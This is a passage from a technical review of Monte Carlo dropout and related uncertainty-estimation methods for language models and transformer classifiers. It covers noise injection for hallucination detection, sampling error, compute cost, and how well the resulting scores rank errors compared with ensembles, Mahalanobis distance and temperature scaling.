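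Rescaling all the variances by the same factor affects calibration but not AUROC, which depends only on their ranking. At very low dropout rates, the variance on every input is roughly proportional to the rate, so a change from 0.005 to 0.01 should barely change the ranking. A low rate is therefore a reasonable choice for ranking a language model's answers by logit variance. It is less suitable for comparing generated text across dropout masks, because the words change only when a mask moves the logits far enough to put another token first.

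Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, randomly dropped 1% of the outputs of a language model's upper feed-forward blocks. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, fell from 70.11% to 67.50%. When they instead added a small random number to each output, accuracy was 70.83%.

That is a large effect for such a low rate. They suggest that dropping a unit can remove critical information altogether, while added noise only blurs it. The size of the activations probably matters too. At a rate of 0.01, dropout gives an activation of 20 a standard deviation of 2.0. The noise added in their main example, a random number between 0 and 0.07, has a standard deviation of 0.02 whatever the activation is. Dropout therefore disturbs an activation of 20 a hundred times as much as the noise does, but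 an activation of 0.1 only half as much.

The comparison is small. If they used all 1,221 questions in their CommonsenseQA set, the loss of 2.6 points is about 32 questions. They tried only one dropout rate at one position, and other work has used much higher rates at other positions, such as 0.1 for attention in *Distilling What Matters*. They report accuracy but not AUROC for dropout, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement between the masked networks would have identified wrong answers.

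### Noise instead of masks

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues built their method on the added noise. For each question, it works like this:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and α, one for each entry of a feed-forward block's output.
2. Add this vector to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token.
3. Generate an answer, choosing each token at random with a temperature of 0.5.
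4. Repeat with a new vector until there are ten answers.
5. Group identical answers and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. (For free-form answers, software groups those with similar meanings.)

The most common answer counts as the model's answer, and the entropy is its uncertainty score.

Using the same vector for a whole answer has the same advantage as using the same mask, since each answer comes from a single altered network. Adding a constant vector to a block's output is equivalent to changing its biases, the constants that many networks add after multiplying by the weights. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treat the altered network as a draw from an approximate posterior centred on the trained weights. But they choose the width of that distribution rather than fitting it to training data, so their method also tests sensitivity, though it disturbs the network less than dropout does.

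They use the same vector in every affected layer because the model adds each layer's output to a running total. Independent noise from eight layers partly cancels, so its standard deviation in the total is only about 2.8 times that from one layer, compared with about 8 times for shared noise. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B was 76.53% without noise, 80.20% with independent noise and 82.70% with shared noise. Both kinds used the same α, so shared noise was stronger overall, and a larger α for the independent noise might have closed part of the gap.

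For Llama-2-7B-chat, noise with α = 0.07 raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 71.56% to 76.14%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 23.64% without noise and 24.09% with it. The AUROC rose for all six models on all three datasets, although in one case by only 0.02 points:

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.36 → 57.11 | 58.97 → 61.71 | 68.65 → 69.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.53 → 82.70 | 70.72 → 72.83 | 77.40 → 78.49 |
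| Phi-3-mini | 65.86 → 72.51 | 75.05 → 76.60 | 82.00 → 82.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.85 → 78.50 | 76.52 → 79.55 | 75.86 → 77.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.56 → 76.14 | 70.59 → 71.56 | 74.03 → 75.05 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.20 → 79.25 | 67.55 → 69.10 | 73.39 → 75.10 |

The average gain was 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CommonsenseQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger when the model writes out its reasoning because the effect of the noise accumulates over many steps. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the epistemic reading, because noise helped least on TriviaQA, the dataset closest to the stationmaster question, where the model either learned a fact or didn't. Noise also produced small gains on TriviaQA with five other uncertainty scores, from 0.5 to 1.7 points. For semantic entropy, AUROC rose from 75.70% to 77.21%.

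Noise seems to help by more than making the answers more varied, which a higher temperature could also do. On GSM8K, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 brought further improvement, while raising the temperature to 1.0 without noise did not. With the temperature at zero, so that all the variation came from the noise, entropy was still higher on questions the model got wrong. The scores from noise alone and from temperature alone had a correlation of 0.58, so they overlap only partly.

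The size of the noise mattered more than where it was added or whether it was centred on zero. On CommonsenseQA, adding noise to the lower, middle, upper or all layers raised AUROC from 67.55% to between 69.10% and 70.68%, provided that α was smaller for the lower layers and smallest when all layers had noise. Noise centred on zero did almost as well as noise that was always positive. But Liu, Pourreza and colleagues used validation data to choose α separately for each model and dataset. When they used one setting for Llama-3.2-3B on all three datasets, scaled to the size of the activations, AUROC on GSM8K rose to 79.94% instead of 82.70%. A user who lacks labelled questions similar to their own task for choosing α will therefore probably get a smaller gain.

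### Nineteen smaller models

The widest test of how dropout at inference affects transformers covers older and much smaller models. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 models with about 4 million to 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, to make true-or-false judgments. They used 800 items for training and 200 for testing. Half the items, which they call a memory task, paired a question about a Wikipedia passage with either its correct answer or the answer to another question. The other half, the reasoning task, paired the description of an everyday event with a right or wrong continuation.

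Caiado and Hahsler ran 100 passes in each of five settings: no dropout, a rate of 0.1 throughout, 0.6 in attention and 0.1 in the feed-forward layers, 0.1 in attention and 0.6 in the feed-forward layers, and 0.6 in both. At 0.1 throughout, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than without dropout. Accuracy fell most in roberta-base-squad2, a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned for question answering, from 73.5% to 49.7%. ALBERT fell from 64.0% to 48.9%, and the larger of two DeBERTa models from 80.0% to 70.0%. They conclude that specialised models develop brittle representations and that users should not run MC dropout on them.

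Accuracy fell in 10 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence of harm, because chance would lower it in about half of them if dropout made no difference. Average accuracy across all 19 fell only from 65.6% to 64.2%. The five worst-affected models lost 59.5 points in total, so the other 14 gained a little over 2 points each on average. Random masks should not generally make single passes more accurate. With 200 test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 3 points, so many of the smaller changes, in both directions, are probably noise.

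A loss of 24 points is much too large to be noise, but its cause is unclear. For roberta-base-squad2, the standard deviation of accuracy between passes was 3.1 points, close to the 3.5 expected if every judgment were a coin toss. A dropout rate of 0.1 is normal for RoBERTa in training and would not usually reduce its accuracy to chance. Caiado and Hahsler don't state the dropout rate during fine-tuning, or whether each setting used the same fine-tuned weights. If they fine-tuned again for each setting, a single failed training run could also explain the result.

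Two other results raise doubts about whether the dropout settings took effect in every model. ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes with dropout supposedly off, so some random layer was probably still active. GPT-Neo's accuracy did not vary at a dropout rate of 0.1. Caiado and Hahsler interpret this as stability, but accuracy would also stay constant if the setting never reached the model, which could happen because model families use different names for their dropout settings.

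They also report that dropout hurts memory much more than reasoning. With rates of 0.6 in both places, average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 53.3% on the memory task and from 50.8% to 49.7% on the reasoning task. Guessing gives 50% on the reasoning task, so accuracy there was already near chance without dropout and had little room to fall. The drop on the memory task is more informative, although 0.6 is far above any usual training rate.

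The main limitation of Caiado and Hahsler's study as a test of MC dropout is how they scored it. They computed accuracy separately for each of the 100 passes and then averaged the results, whereas MC dropout averages the predictions first and scores the average. If 60 of the 100 passes are right about an item, that item counts as 0.6 correct in their measure, but a majority vote would get it right. The digit tests of Srivastava and colleagues, where it took many thinned networks to match the full one, give reason to expect this gap. Caiado and Hahsler's measure of robustness, a standard deviation, shows only how much a model's accuracy on the whole test set varies between passes. They did not check whether the passes disagreed more on the items that the model got wrong, as they would need to for disagreement to work as an uncertainty score.

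### Dropout in adapters

Fine-tuning offers a way to have dropout in both training and inference without pretraining a model again. An adapter of the common LoRA type leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input vector x, the output becomes

W x + s × B A (mask × x)

where s is a fixed scaling factor and the mask applies ordinary dropout to the entries of x. The frozen part receives the whole input, and only the adapter receives the masked one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 8 × 4,096 weights in each of its two matrices, or 65,536 in total, which is 0.4% as many.

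Masking an entry of the adapter's input x has the same effect as zeroing a column of A, which is the form Gal and Ghahramani gave their approximate posterior. Fine-tuning fits A under these masks, so keeping them on at inference, at the same rate, matches the conditions the adapter was trained in. The base model need not have had dropout in pretraining, because the masks don't apply to its weights. The user does need to keep the adapter separate, because adding s × B A to W after fine-tuning, as many people do to make the model faster, leaves no adapter input to mask.

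The drawback is that the spread covers only what fine-tuning added. In the Bayesian reading, W counts as known exactly, as does B, which has no mask of its own. Suppose the base model contributes 6 to the logit gap between two surnames and the adapter contributes 0.5, in ten equal parts. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance of the gap is 0.0028, whether the base model's 6 comes from thousands of documents or from none. At the start of fine-tuning, B usually contains only zeros, so the masks have no effect and the spread is zero on every question.

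Adapter dropout is therefore better suited to measuring uncertainty about the fine-tuning task than to detecting gaps in what the model learned in pretraining, and those gaps cause many hallucinated facts. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand legal documents might show a wider spread on types of clause that were rare in those documents, but there is much less reason to expect one on the stationmaster question.

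Other Bayesian treatments of adapters have the same limitation, including two described in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). BLoB learns both a mean and a covariance during fine-tuning, so the data determine how much noise each weight gets, whereas with adapter dropout the user picks one rate. Training-Free Bayesianization turns an already trained adapter into a distribution without further training. (A later section covers how such methods perform on benchmarks.) Fine-tuning all the weights with dropout on would extend the masks to the base model, but a few passes over a small dataset may not adapt billions of weights to them.

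## How many passes are needed and what they cost

Every stochastic pass takes computation, and a score from a few passes only estimates the score that unlimited passes would give. How many passes are worth running depends mostly on whether the user wants to rank answers or compare each score with a fixed cut-off.

### Sampling error

Let σ² be the variance that unlimited passes would give for some output, such as the gap between two logits. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard formulas for the error after T passes. The average of the T outputs has a standard error of σ/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. The sample variance is itself a random quantity, with a variance of

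(1/T) × (μ₄ − σ⁴ × (T−3)/(T−1))

where μ₄ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, μ₄ is 3σ⁴ and the expression simplifies to 2σ⁴/(T−1). Its square root, divided by σ², is the relative error:

relative error of the variance ≈ √(2/(T−1))

If the outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is 100% of the true variance for three passes, 47% for ten, 32% for 20 and 14% for 100. In tests on small networks that solve differential equations, Pim and Pryer found that the sampling variances of the estimated mean and the estimated variance both fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of passes.

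The bell curve is a fair assumption when many units each contribute a little to the output, but not when one unit largely determines it. If a name depends on a single unit and the dropout rate is 0.1, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten passes drops that unit, and the measured variance is then zero. The relative error of the variance estimate is 86%, compared with 47% under the bell curve. At a rate of 0.01, the chance that ten passes miss the unit rises to 90%. The low rates that suit models trained without dropout therefore require more passes to detect this kind of fragility.

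### Mutual information comes out too low

More passes reduce the noise in every score, but the mutual information estimate is also biased low. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single passes. The second term is unbiased for any number of passes T. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) explains that the first is too low on average because the average of a few passes varies around the true average and the entropy curve bends downwards, so this variation lowers the entropy on average. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/T.

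The small-spread approximation from earlier gives the size of the bias. With two classes, the averaged probability has a sampling variance of (probability variance)/T. Multiplying by half the curvature of the entropy, 1/(2P(1−P)), gives a shortfall of

mutual information / T

The estimate is therefore about 10% too low with ten passes and 20% too low with five. The variance of the probabilities is too low by the same percentages if the formula divides by T, the number of passes. Dividing by T−1 avoids this error when calculating the variance of the logits.

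When passes disagree completely, the approximation no longer holds, but the estimate is still biased. In the earlier stationmaster example, half the passes put all their probability on one surname and half on another, so the true mutual information is 0.693 nats. With two passes, the estimate averages 0.347 because the passes agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero. The average rises to 0.577 with five passes and 0.640 with ten.

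*Structural Limits* corrects for this with the jackknife, a method from the 1950s. It recomputes the score T times, leaving out a different pass each time, and takes

T × (score from all passes) − (T−1) × (average score with one pass left out)

With two passes in the surname example, the corrected score is 0 when they agree and 1.386 when they disagree, which averages to the correct 0.693. But 1.386 is twice the maximum possible mutual information for two surnames. The correction helps compare average scores at different values of T, but it makes the score for any single question noisier.

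### Rankings need fewer passes than thresholds

Suppose a system flags every answer whose gap variance exceeds 0.5. An answer with a true variance of 0.4 should not be flagged, but with ten passes its estimated variance exceeds 0.5 about 26% of the time. Even with 100 passes, this happens about 5% of the time.

A ranking can tolerate far more noise, because variances often differ between questions by large factors. If one answer has a true variance of 0.1 and another 1, ranking them from ten passes gives the wrong order about 0.1% of the time. If the variances are 0.1 and 0.2, the order is wrong 16% of the time, but swapping two answers that close matters less to the overall ranking. The bias in mutual information also does little harm to a ranking, because with a fixed T and a small spread it lowers all the scores by the same percentage.

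The table combines these effects. Its last column shows the AUROC after T passes for a score that would reach 75% with unlimited passes. This column assumes that the natural logarithm of the true variance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, both among errors and among correct answers.

| Passes (T) | Relative error of the variance | Shortfall in mutual information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
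| 3 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 71% | 20% | 70% |
| 10 | 47% | 10% | 73% |
| 20 | 32% | 5% | 74% |
| 100 | 14% | 1% | 75% |

Under these assumptions, increasing the number of passes from 3 to 10 gains six points, while increasing it from 20 to 100 gains only one. If the true variances were closer together, more passes would be worth running.

Published experiments fit this pattern loosely. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes on two-class problems and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. *CLUE* (2025) found five passes enough for some models, but used 20 for others because the number of passes clearly affected the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *Dropout Strikes Back* (Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov, 2020) needed more than 100 passes before the log-likelihood stopped improving on a ship-propulsion dataset. Log-likelihood depends on the absolute size of the variance,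 so it is closer to the threshold case than to the ranking case.

### What the passes cost in a language model

*Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that repeated passes slow inference most for large models. In a language model, the compute needed also depends on how the work divides between processing the prompt and generating the answer.

The model processes all the prompt's tokens together but writes the answer one token at a time, and at each step of writing the hardware has to read every weight from memory. Reading the prompt therefore keeps the processor busy, while writing mostly keeps it waiting for memory. In both phases, the arithmetic comes to about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. (Attention adds some more, which the example below ignores.)

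An example model has 8 billion weights stored in two bytes each and runs on hardware that performs 400 trillion operations per second and reads 3 trillion bytes per second. The prompt has 2,000 tokens, the answer has 200, and T = 10. In an ordinary run, processing the prompt takes 32 trillion operations and 0.08 seconds, and generating the answer takes 3.2 trillion operations and about 1.1 seconds.

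| Procedure | Operations (trillions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 35 | 1.2 |
| Ten answers sampled from one unmasked network, in a batch | 64 | 1.3 |
| Ten masked networks, one after another | 352 | 11.7 |
| Ten masked networks, in a batch | 352 | 2.1 |
| One ordinary answer, then scored under ten masks in a batch | 387 | 2.0 |

Batching processes several sequences together, so the hardware reads each weight once per step for all ten passes. This works with dropout because the masks change only the activations, so every pass uses the same weights. Ten separately trained models would need 160 GB for their weights instead of 16 GB. Batching cuts the time from ten times that of an ordinary answer to less than twice, but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. It helps less on a busy server, which already fills its batches with different users' questions, because ten masks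 take up about as much room as ten users' questions.

The second row compares the computation needed for MC dropout with that for ordinary random sampling. Ten answers sampled from one unmasked network can share a single pass over the prompt, whereas each masked network has to process the prompt separately. With this prompt, MC dropout needs 5.5 times as many operations as temperature sampling for the same number of answers. With a 20-token prompt, the two methods would need about the same number of operations.

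The stored keys and values also take up memory. If the model has 32 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers for every token, one token takes 131,072 bytes. The 2,200 tokens take 0.29 GB for one mask and 2.9 GB for ten. That is manageable next to 16 GB of weights, but a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take 131 GB for ten masks.

Multiple passes are much easier to run on small models. Caiado and Hahsler batched their passes and ran all the evaluations of their 19 models in about 28 GPU-hours.

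### Dropout in the last layer only

In *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (2021), Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues tried to avoid most of this computation by sampling only the last dropout layer. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a text classifier with 110 million weights and 37 dropout layers in its main body, and measured how long 20 passes took on two test sets, one of film reviews to label as positive or negative and one of sentence pairs to label as paraphrases or not.

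| Method | Film reviews (seconds) | Paraphrases (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 3.07 | 1.43 |
| Dropout in all layers | 65.5 | 30.2 |
| Dropout in the last layer | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Diverse masks in the last layer | 3.33 | 1.57 |

If dropout is off in the main body of the network, the body produces the same final vector on every pass, so the software computes that vector once. It then repeats only the softmax and the last linear layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights.

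In a language model, the last layer is larger because it produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens and final vectors of 4,096 numbers, it has 524 million weights, or 6.6% of the example model's 8 billion. But only the 200 answer tokens need scoring, so ten masks add about 2.1 trillion operations, or 6% of those needed for the ordinary answer. The single-unit formula gives the logit variance without sampling.

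The saving came at a cost in error detection. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of about 79% on each of three tasks. With dropout in all layers, the three scores gained between 2.8 and 7.5 points (the next section covers these results). Sampling only the last layer gave these changes from the baseline, in points:

| Score | Masks | Film reviews | Paraphrases | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled maximum probability | Ordinary | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
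| Sampled maximum probability | Diverse | +3.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Probability variance | Ordinary | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Probability variance | Diverse | +2.7 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Mutual information | Ordinary | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |
| Mutual information | Diverse | +0.7 | +2.1 | −2.0 |

With ordinary masks, last-layer dropout never beat a single pass. This is not very surprising, because the final vector is fixed and the masks measure only how evenly the logits depend on its entries, not whether the layers below would have produced a different vector. Averaging over these masks also nearly reproduces the ordinary prediction, which explains why the sampled maximum probability hardly changed.

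### Diverse masks

The diverse masks come from a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random sets whose members tend to differ from one another. Tsymbalov and colleagues observed that many units in a layer are highly correlated, so that ordinary masks often keep several units that do nearly the same job. Their method first records the units' activations on representative inputs and computes the matrix C of correlations between them. It then keeps a set of units S with probability

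det(C_S) / det(C + I)

where C_S contains only the rows and columns for the units in S, and I is the identity matrix. For two units with correlation c, the determinant is 1 − c². A pair with a correlation of 0.1 scores 0.99 and a pair with a correlation of 0.9 scores 0.19, so the process is about five times as likely to keep exactly the first pair as exactly the second. To leave the layer's average output unchanged, the method divides each surviving activation by that unit's probability of surviving.

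Drawing a mask takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the layer's width. But the masks don't depend on the input, so the user can draw them once and reuse them for every question.

Tsymbalov and colleagues tried two determinantal methods on six small regression datasets. One of the two always had the best log-likelihood, and the basic version already worked well with ten passes. They then split a dataset about concrete at the median of one feature, trained networks on one half, and tested them on the other. With diverse masks, 70% of the unfamiliar points had higher uncertainty than 80% of the training data, compared with 55% for ordinary masks. The standard deviations were above 25 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence.

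In Shelmanov and colleagues' experiments, mutual information from diverse masks was 4.5 to 5.4 points worse than from full-network dropout, though it took far less computation. They also chose the share of units to keep separately for each ELECTRA task, and kept as few as 30% on film reviews. Ordinary masks got worse at dropout rates above 0.1, so the higher rate alone does not explain the improvement from diverse masks. Diverse masks draw from a different distribution with a different spread, so they do not give a more precise estimate of the spread under ordinary dropout. The Bayesian derivation does not cover this distribution.

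### Multilevel sampling

Pim and Pryer's multilevel method is the only one of the newer attempts to save computation that still estimates the ordinary dropout mean and variance. It divides a budget of passes among groups of different sizes, for example 4, 8 and 16, with most of the groups being small. The method averages the results of the groups of 4, then adds the average change when a group grows from 4 passes to 8, and the average change from 8 to 16. The larger groups reuse the passes of the smaller ones, so these changes have little noise.

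This approach is very effective in simulations where the fast version is biased, such as one on a coarse grid, because a few slow runs can correct many fast ones. With dropout, the average of four passes is already unbiased, so the true value of each correction is zero and measuring it only adds noise. By Pim and Pryer's formulas, the best division of 1,000 passes among groups of 4, 8 and 16 gives the mean a sampling variance of 0.0058σ², while averaging all 1,000 passes gives 0.001σ². They report efficiency gains over ordinary MC dropout for the same amount of computation, but their tests with a fixed amount of computation compare different divisions among levels and leave out this simple average. Pooling all the passes is probably the better way to estimate the dropout spread.

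### Randomness within a single pass

*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dropout masks with random mixes of hidden states. Neighbouring layers in the upper part of a language model often have similar hidden states. FLUE takes a run of layers whose states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and mixes those states, using new random weights for each sample. Each mix gives a slightly different prediction for the next token, so a single pass through the network gives as many samples as the user wants. A small trained network then turns the token scores into a score for the whole answer.

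Gao and colleagues prove that their method's output distribution approaches that of MC dropout as the layers become identical and the mixing weights become equal. But the mixing is no longer random in that limit, so the proof gives little reason to expect the two methods' outputs to have the same spread in practice. They did not test MC dropout for comparison.

For Llama-2-7B on a sample of reading-comprehension questions, FLUE took 15 minutes and reached an AUROC of 83.7%, while semantic entropy with ten generated answers took 76 minutes and reached 77.4%. Averaged over eight models, FLUE scored 2 to 5 points higher than semantic entropy on three of five datasets, but lower on arithmetic problems (77.0% against 86.9%) and biomedical questions (80.7% against 86.7%). FLUE has a trained component and semantic entropy does not, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of training.

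### Small draft models

Some systems speed up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use disagreement among six draft models as a substitute for disagreement among versions of the large one. The uncertainty score is the mutual information formula applied to the draft models, plus the KL divergence of their average prediction from the large model's prediction. The second term is included because the draft models can agree with each other and still differ from the large one.

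Estimating uncertainty from 3-billion-weight draft models also replaces the dropout spread. The reference for this estimate comes from three copies of an 8-billion-weight model with Gaussian noise added to the weights. Training the drafts on separate parts of the large model's output reduced the error against this reference from 0.327 to 0.204.

Matching the reference more closely did not improve error detection. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 78.4% with trained drafts and 78.5% with untrained ones. TokUR, which perturbs the large model's own weights, reached 78.2%, and drafts with 1 billion weights reached 77.8%.

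Park and colleagues measure compute by the number of weights used per token. Three passes of the large model, which has 8 billion weights, use 24 billion. Six 1-billion-weight drafts and one large pass use 14 billion, or 0.58 times as much. With 3-billion-weight drafts, the total is 26 billion, or 1.08 times as much. The version with the smaller drafts still uses 1.75 times as much compute as a single large pass, unless the drafts were going to run anyway. The saving would be larger compared with ten passes of the large model, which use 80 billion.

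### One forward and one backward pass

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid sampling by using the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each weight. If g is the gradient and Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights, the variance of the output is approximately gᵀ Σ g. Computing Σ for a large language model requires its training data, so they assume instead that the weights are independent and equally uncertain. Their uncertainty score is then the sum of the squared entries of g.

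A similar calculation would approximate the dropout spread itself. The single-unit formula extends to activations a_j throughout the network, so that at low rates the variance of an output f is approximately

p/(1−p) × Σ_j (a_j × ∂f/∂a_j)²

and one backward pass gives all these derivatives. Grünefeld and colleagues' score is a different quantity, because dropout disturbs large weights more than small ones and their method treats all weights alike. They left MC dropout out of their tests on language models, as those models had no dropout in training.

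On an H100, a data-centre GPU, the gradient score took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, not counting the time to generate the answer. It was 46 to 107 times faster than the comparison methods, which generate five or ten further answers. Much of the gain comes from processing all the tokens of a finished answer together.

The gradient score's accuracy was poor, with an average AUROC across four models of 52% on TriviaQA and 55% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Combining it with p(1−p), averaged over the answer's tokens, raised these to 61% and 63%. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 69% and 55%. The gradient score also has an unknown scale for each model, so it can rank one model's answers, but a threshold chosen for one model can't be used for another. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of three models and tested it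 on the fourth, its average AUROC was below 50% on both datasets.

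## Whether the scores track errors

MC dropout could improve ranking, calibration or accuracy. Better ranking means it more reliably gives wrong answers higher uncertainty scores than right ones. Better calibration means its averaged probabilities are closer to the true share of right answers, and better accuracy means its averaged predictions are right more often. A method can improve one of these without improving the others.

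Catching errors is also a different task from detecting epistemic uncertainty. As Vazhentsev and colleagues point out, models make mistakes on ambiguous input as well as on input their training data covers poorly, so a score for catching errors has to reflect both. This favours the softmax baseline over mutual information, which is meant to exclude aleatoric uncertainty.

### Ranking the errors of classifiers

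Shelmanov and colleagues had more success applying dropout in every layer of ELECTRA than with their last-layer shortcut, which failed to beat a single pass when it used ordinary masks. They ran 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 and measured AUROC on three tasks: labelling film reviews, recognising paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Score | Film reviews | Paraphrases | Grammar |
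|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 79.7% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| Sampled maximum probability | 82.9% | 84.1% | 81.9% |
| Probability variance | 84.4% | 85.8% | 81.6% |
| Mutual information | 84.9% | 86.1% | 81.5% |

The gains on film reviews and paraphrases had standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points across runs, so their exact size is uncertain. The gains on grammar were smaller but varied much less across runs. Shelmanov and colleagues trained on only 2% of the film reviews to imitate a shortage of data, and a measure of missing knowledge should do well under those conditions.

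Much of the improvement came from averaging alone. Sampled maximum probability, which uses only the averaged prediction, accounted for 5.5 of the 7.5 points gained on paraphrases. On grammar it did slightly better than mutual information. The averaged prediction partly reflects disagreement, but a separate disagreement score added at most 2 points.

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a broader comparison on the same three tasks and on finding names in news text. Besides MC dropout and a deep ensemble, they tested the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only one pass. This method uses the training data to compute the average hidden vector μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ of the hidden vectors. For a new input with hidden vector h, the score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

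(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The score is high when h is far from every class relative to the spread of the training vectors in that direction. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a version that rescales the weight matrix of a layer in the classification head during training, so that distances between hidden vectors better reflect differences between inputs.

The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve for ELECTRA, averaged over six training runs. Lower is better.

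| Method | Paraphrases | Film reviews | Grammar | Names (by token) | Names (by sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 | 18.8 |
| MC dropout, sampled maximum probability | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| MC dropout, probability variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 6.3 | 16.1 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 14.2 | 13.0 | 45.1 | 6.4 | 16.3 |
| Deep ensemble, sampled maximum probability | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
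| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, rescaled layer | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 | 17.3 |

On the three classification tasks, MC dropout clearly beat the softmax baseline, but so did the ensemble and the Mahalanobis distance. These three methods mostly differed by no more than the variation between runs. The Mahalanobis distance is the more attractive choice for a classifier if the user has the training data, because it gives similar results without repeated passes.

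On names, by contrast, MC dropout did no better than the softmax baseline for single tokens, and only the ensemble improved substantially on the baseline. For whole sentences, where one mislabelled token counts as an error, MC dropout helped, but again less than the ensemble. Part of the ensemble's lead may come from higher accuracy, because the area under this curve also shrinks when a model makes fewer errors.

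Vazhentsev and colleagues achieved much of the same improvement by changing the training. They added a penalty that applies when the model is more confident on an example it gets wrong than on one it gets right. With this penalty, the softmax baseline improved from 22.3 to 14.6 on paraphrases and from 17.9 to 14.6 on film reviews. These scores nearly match those of the averaged probability from MC dropout, but the baseline needs only a single pass. On grammar, the baseline got worse, rising from 49.5 to 57.0.

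They also estimated how much accuracy would rise if people relabelled the most uncertain 20% of the paraphrase pairs without mistakes. It would rise from 88.4% to 96.0% using MC dropout to pick the pairs, 95.6% using the ensemble and 94.7% using the softmax baseline. Relabelling a random 20% would raise it to only 90.7%. MC dropout's advantage of 1.3 points over the softmax baseline probably overstates what dropout contributes, because the dropout model in this comparison was trained with the confidence penalty and the baseline was not.

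Other comparisons had similar results. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) cites two text classification studies, by Xiao and colleagues and by Holm and colleagues. These studies found that MC dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but that a single softmax pass was competitive, and sometimes better, with much less computation.

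Jiwani and colleagues also describe an error that a disagreement score would need to detect. Their model finds biomarkers in medical notes, where "ER" can mean either oestrogen receptor, a biomarker, or emergency room. In "Patient reported severe chest pain admitted to ER", the model labelled "ER" as a biomarker with a probability of 99.9%, almost the same as in a sentence where the label was right. If the average over masks were also 99.9%, mutual information could be no higher than 0.008 nats. The masks would have to change the probability a lot to expose the mistake, and Jiwani and colleagues did not test whether they do. Instead, they trained a decision tree on the probabilities of the surrounding tokens, which removed between 50% and 90% of the false positives across their models.

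### Better calibration without better ranking

Temperature scaling is the standard remedy for overconfidence. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit held-out labelled examples. In a two-class problem, a logit gap of 4 gives a probability of 98.2%, and a temperature of 2 reduces this to 88.1%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same.

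*UAT-LITE* compares temperature scaling with several versions of MC dropout on BERT. The tasks are deciding whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
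|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 18.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| MC dropout, rate of 0.1 throughout | 17.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| MC dropout, rates of 0.1 to 0.3 | 18.6 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 16.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Ensemble of five models | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

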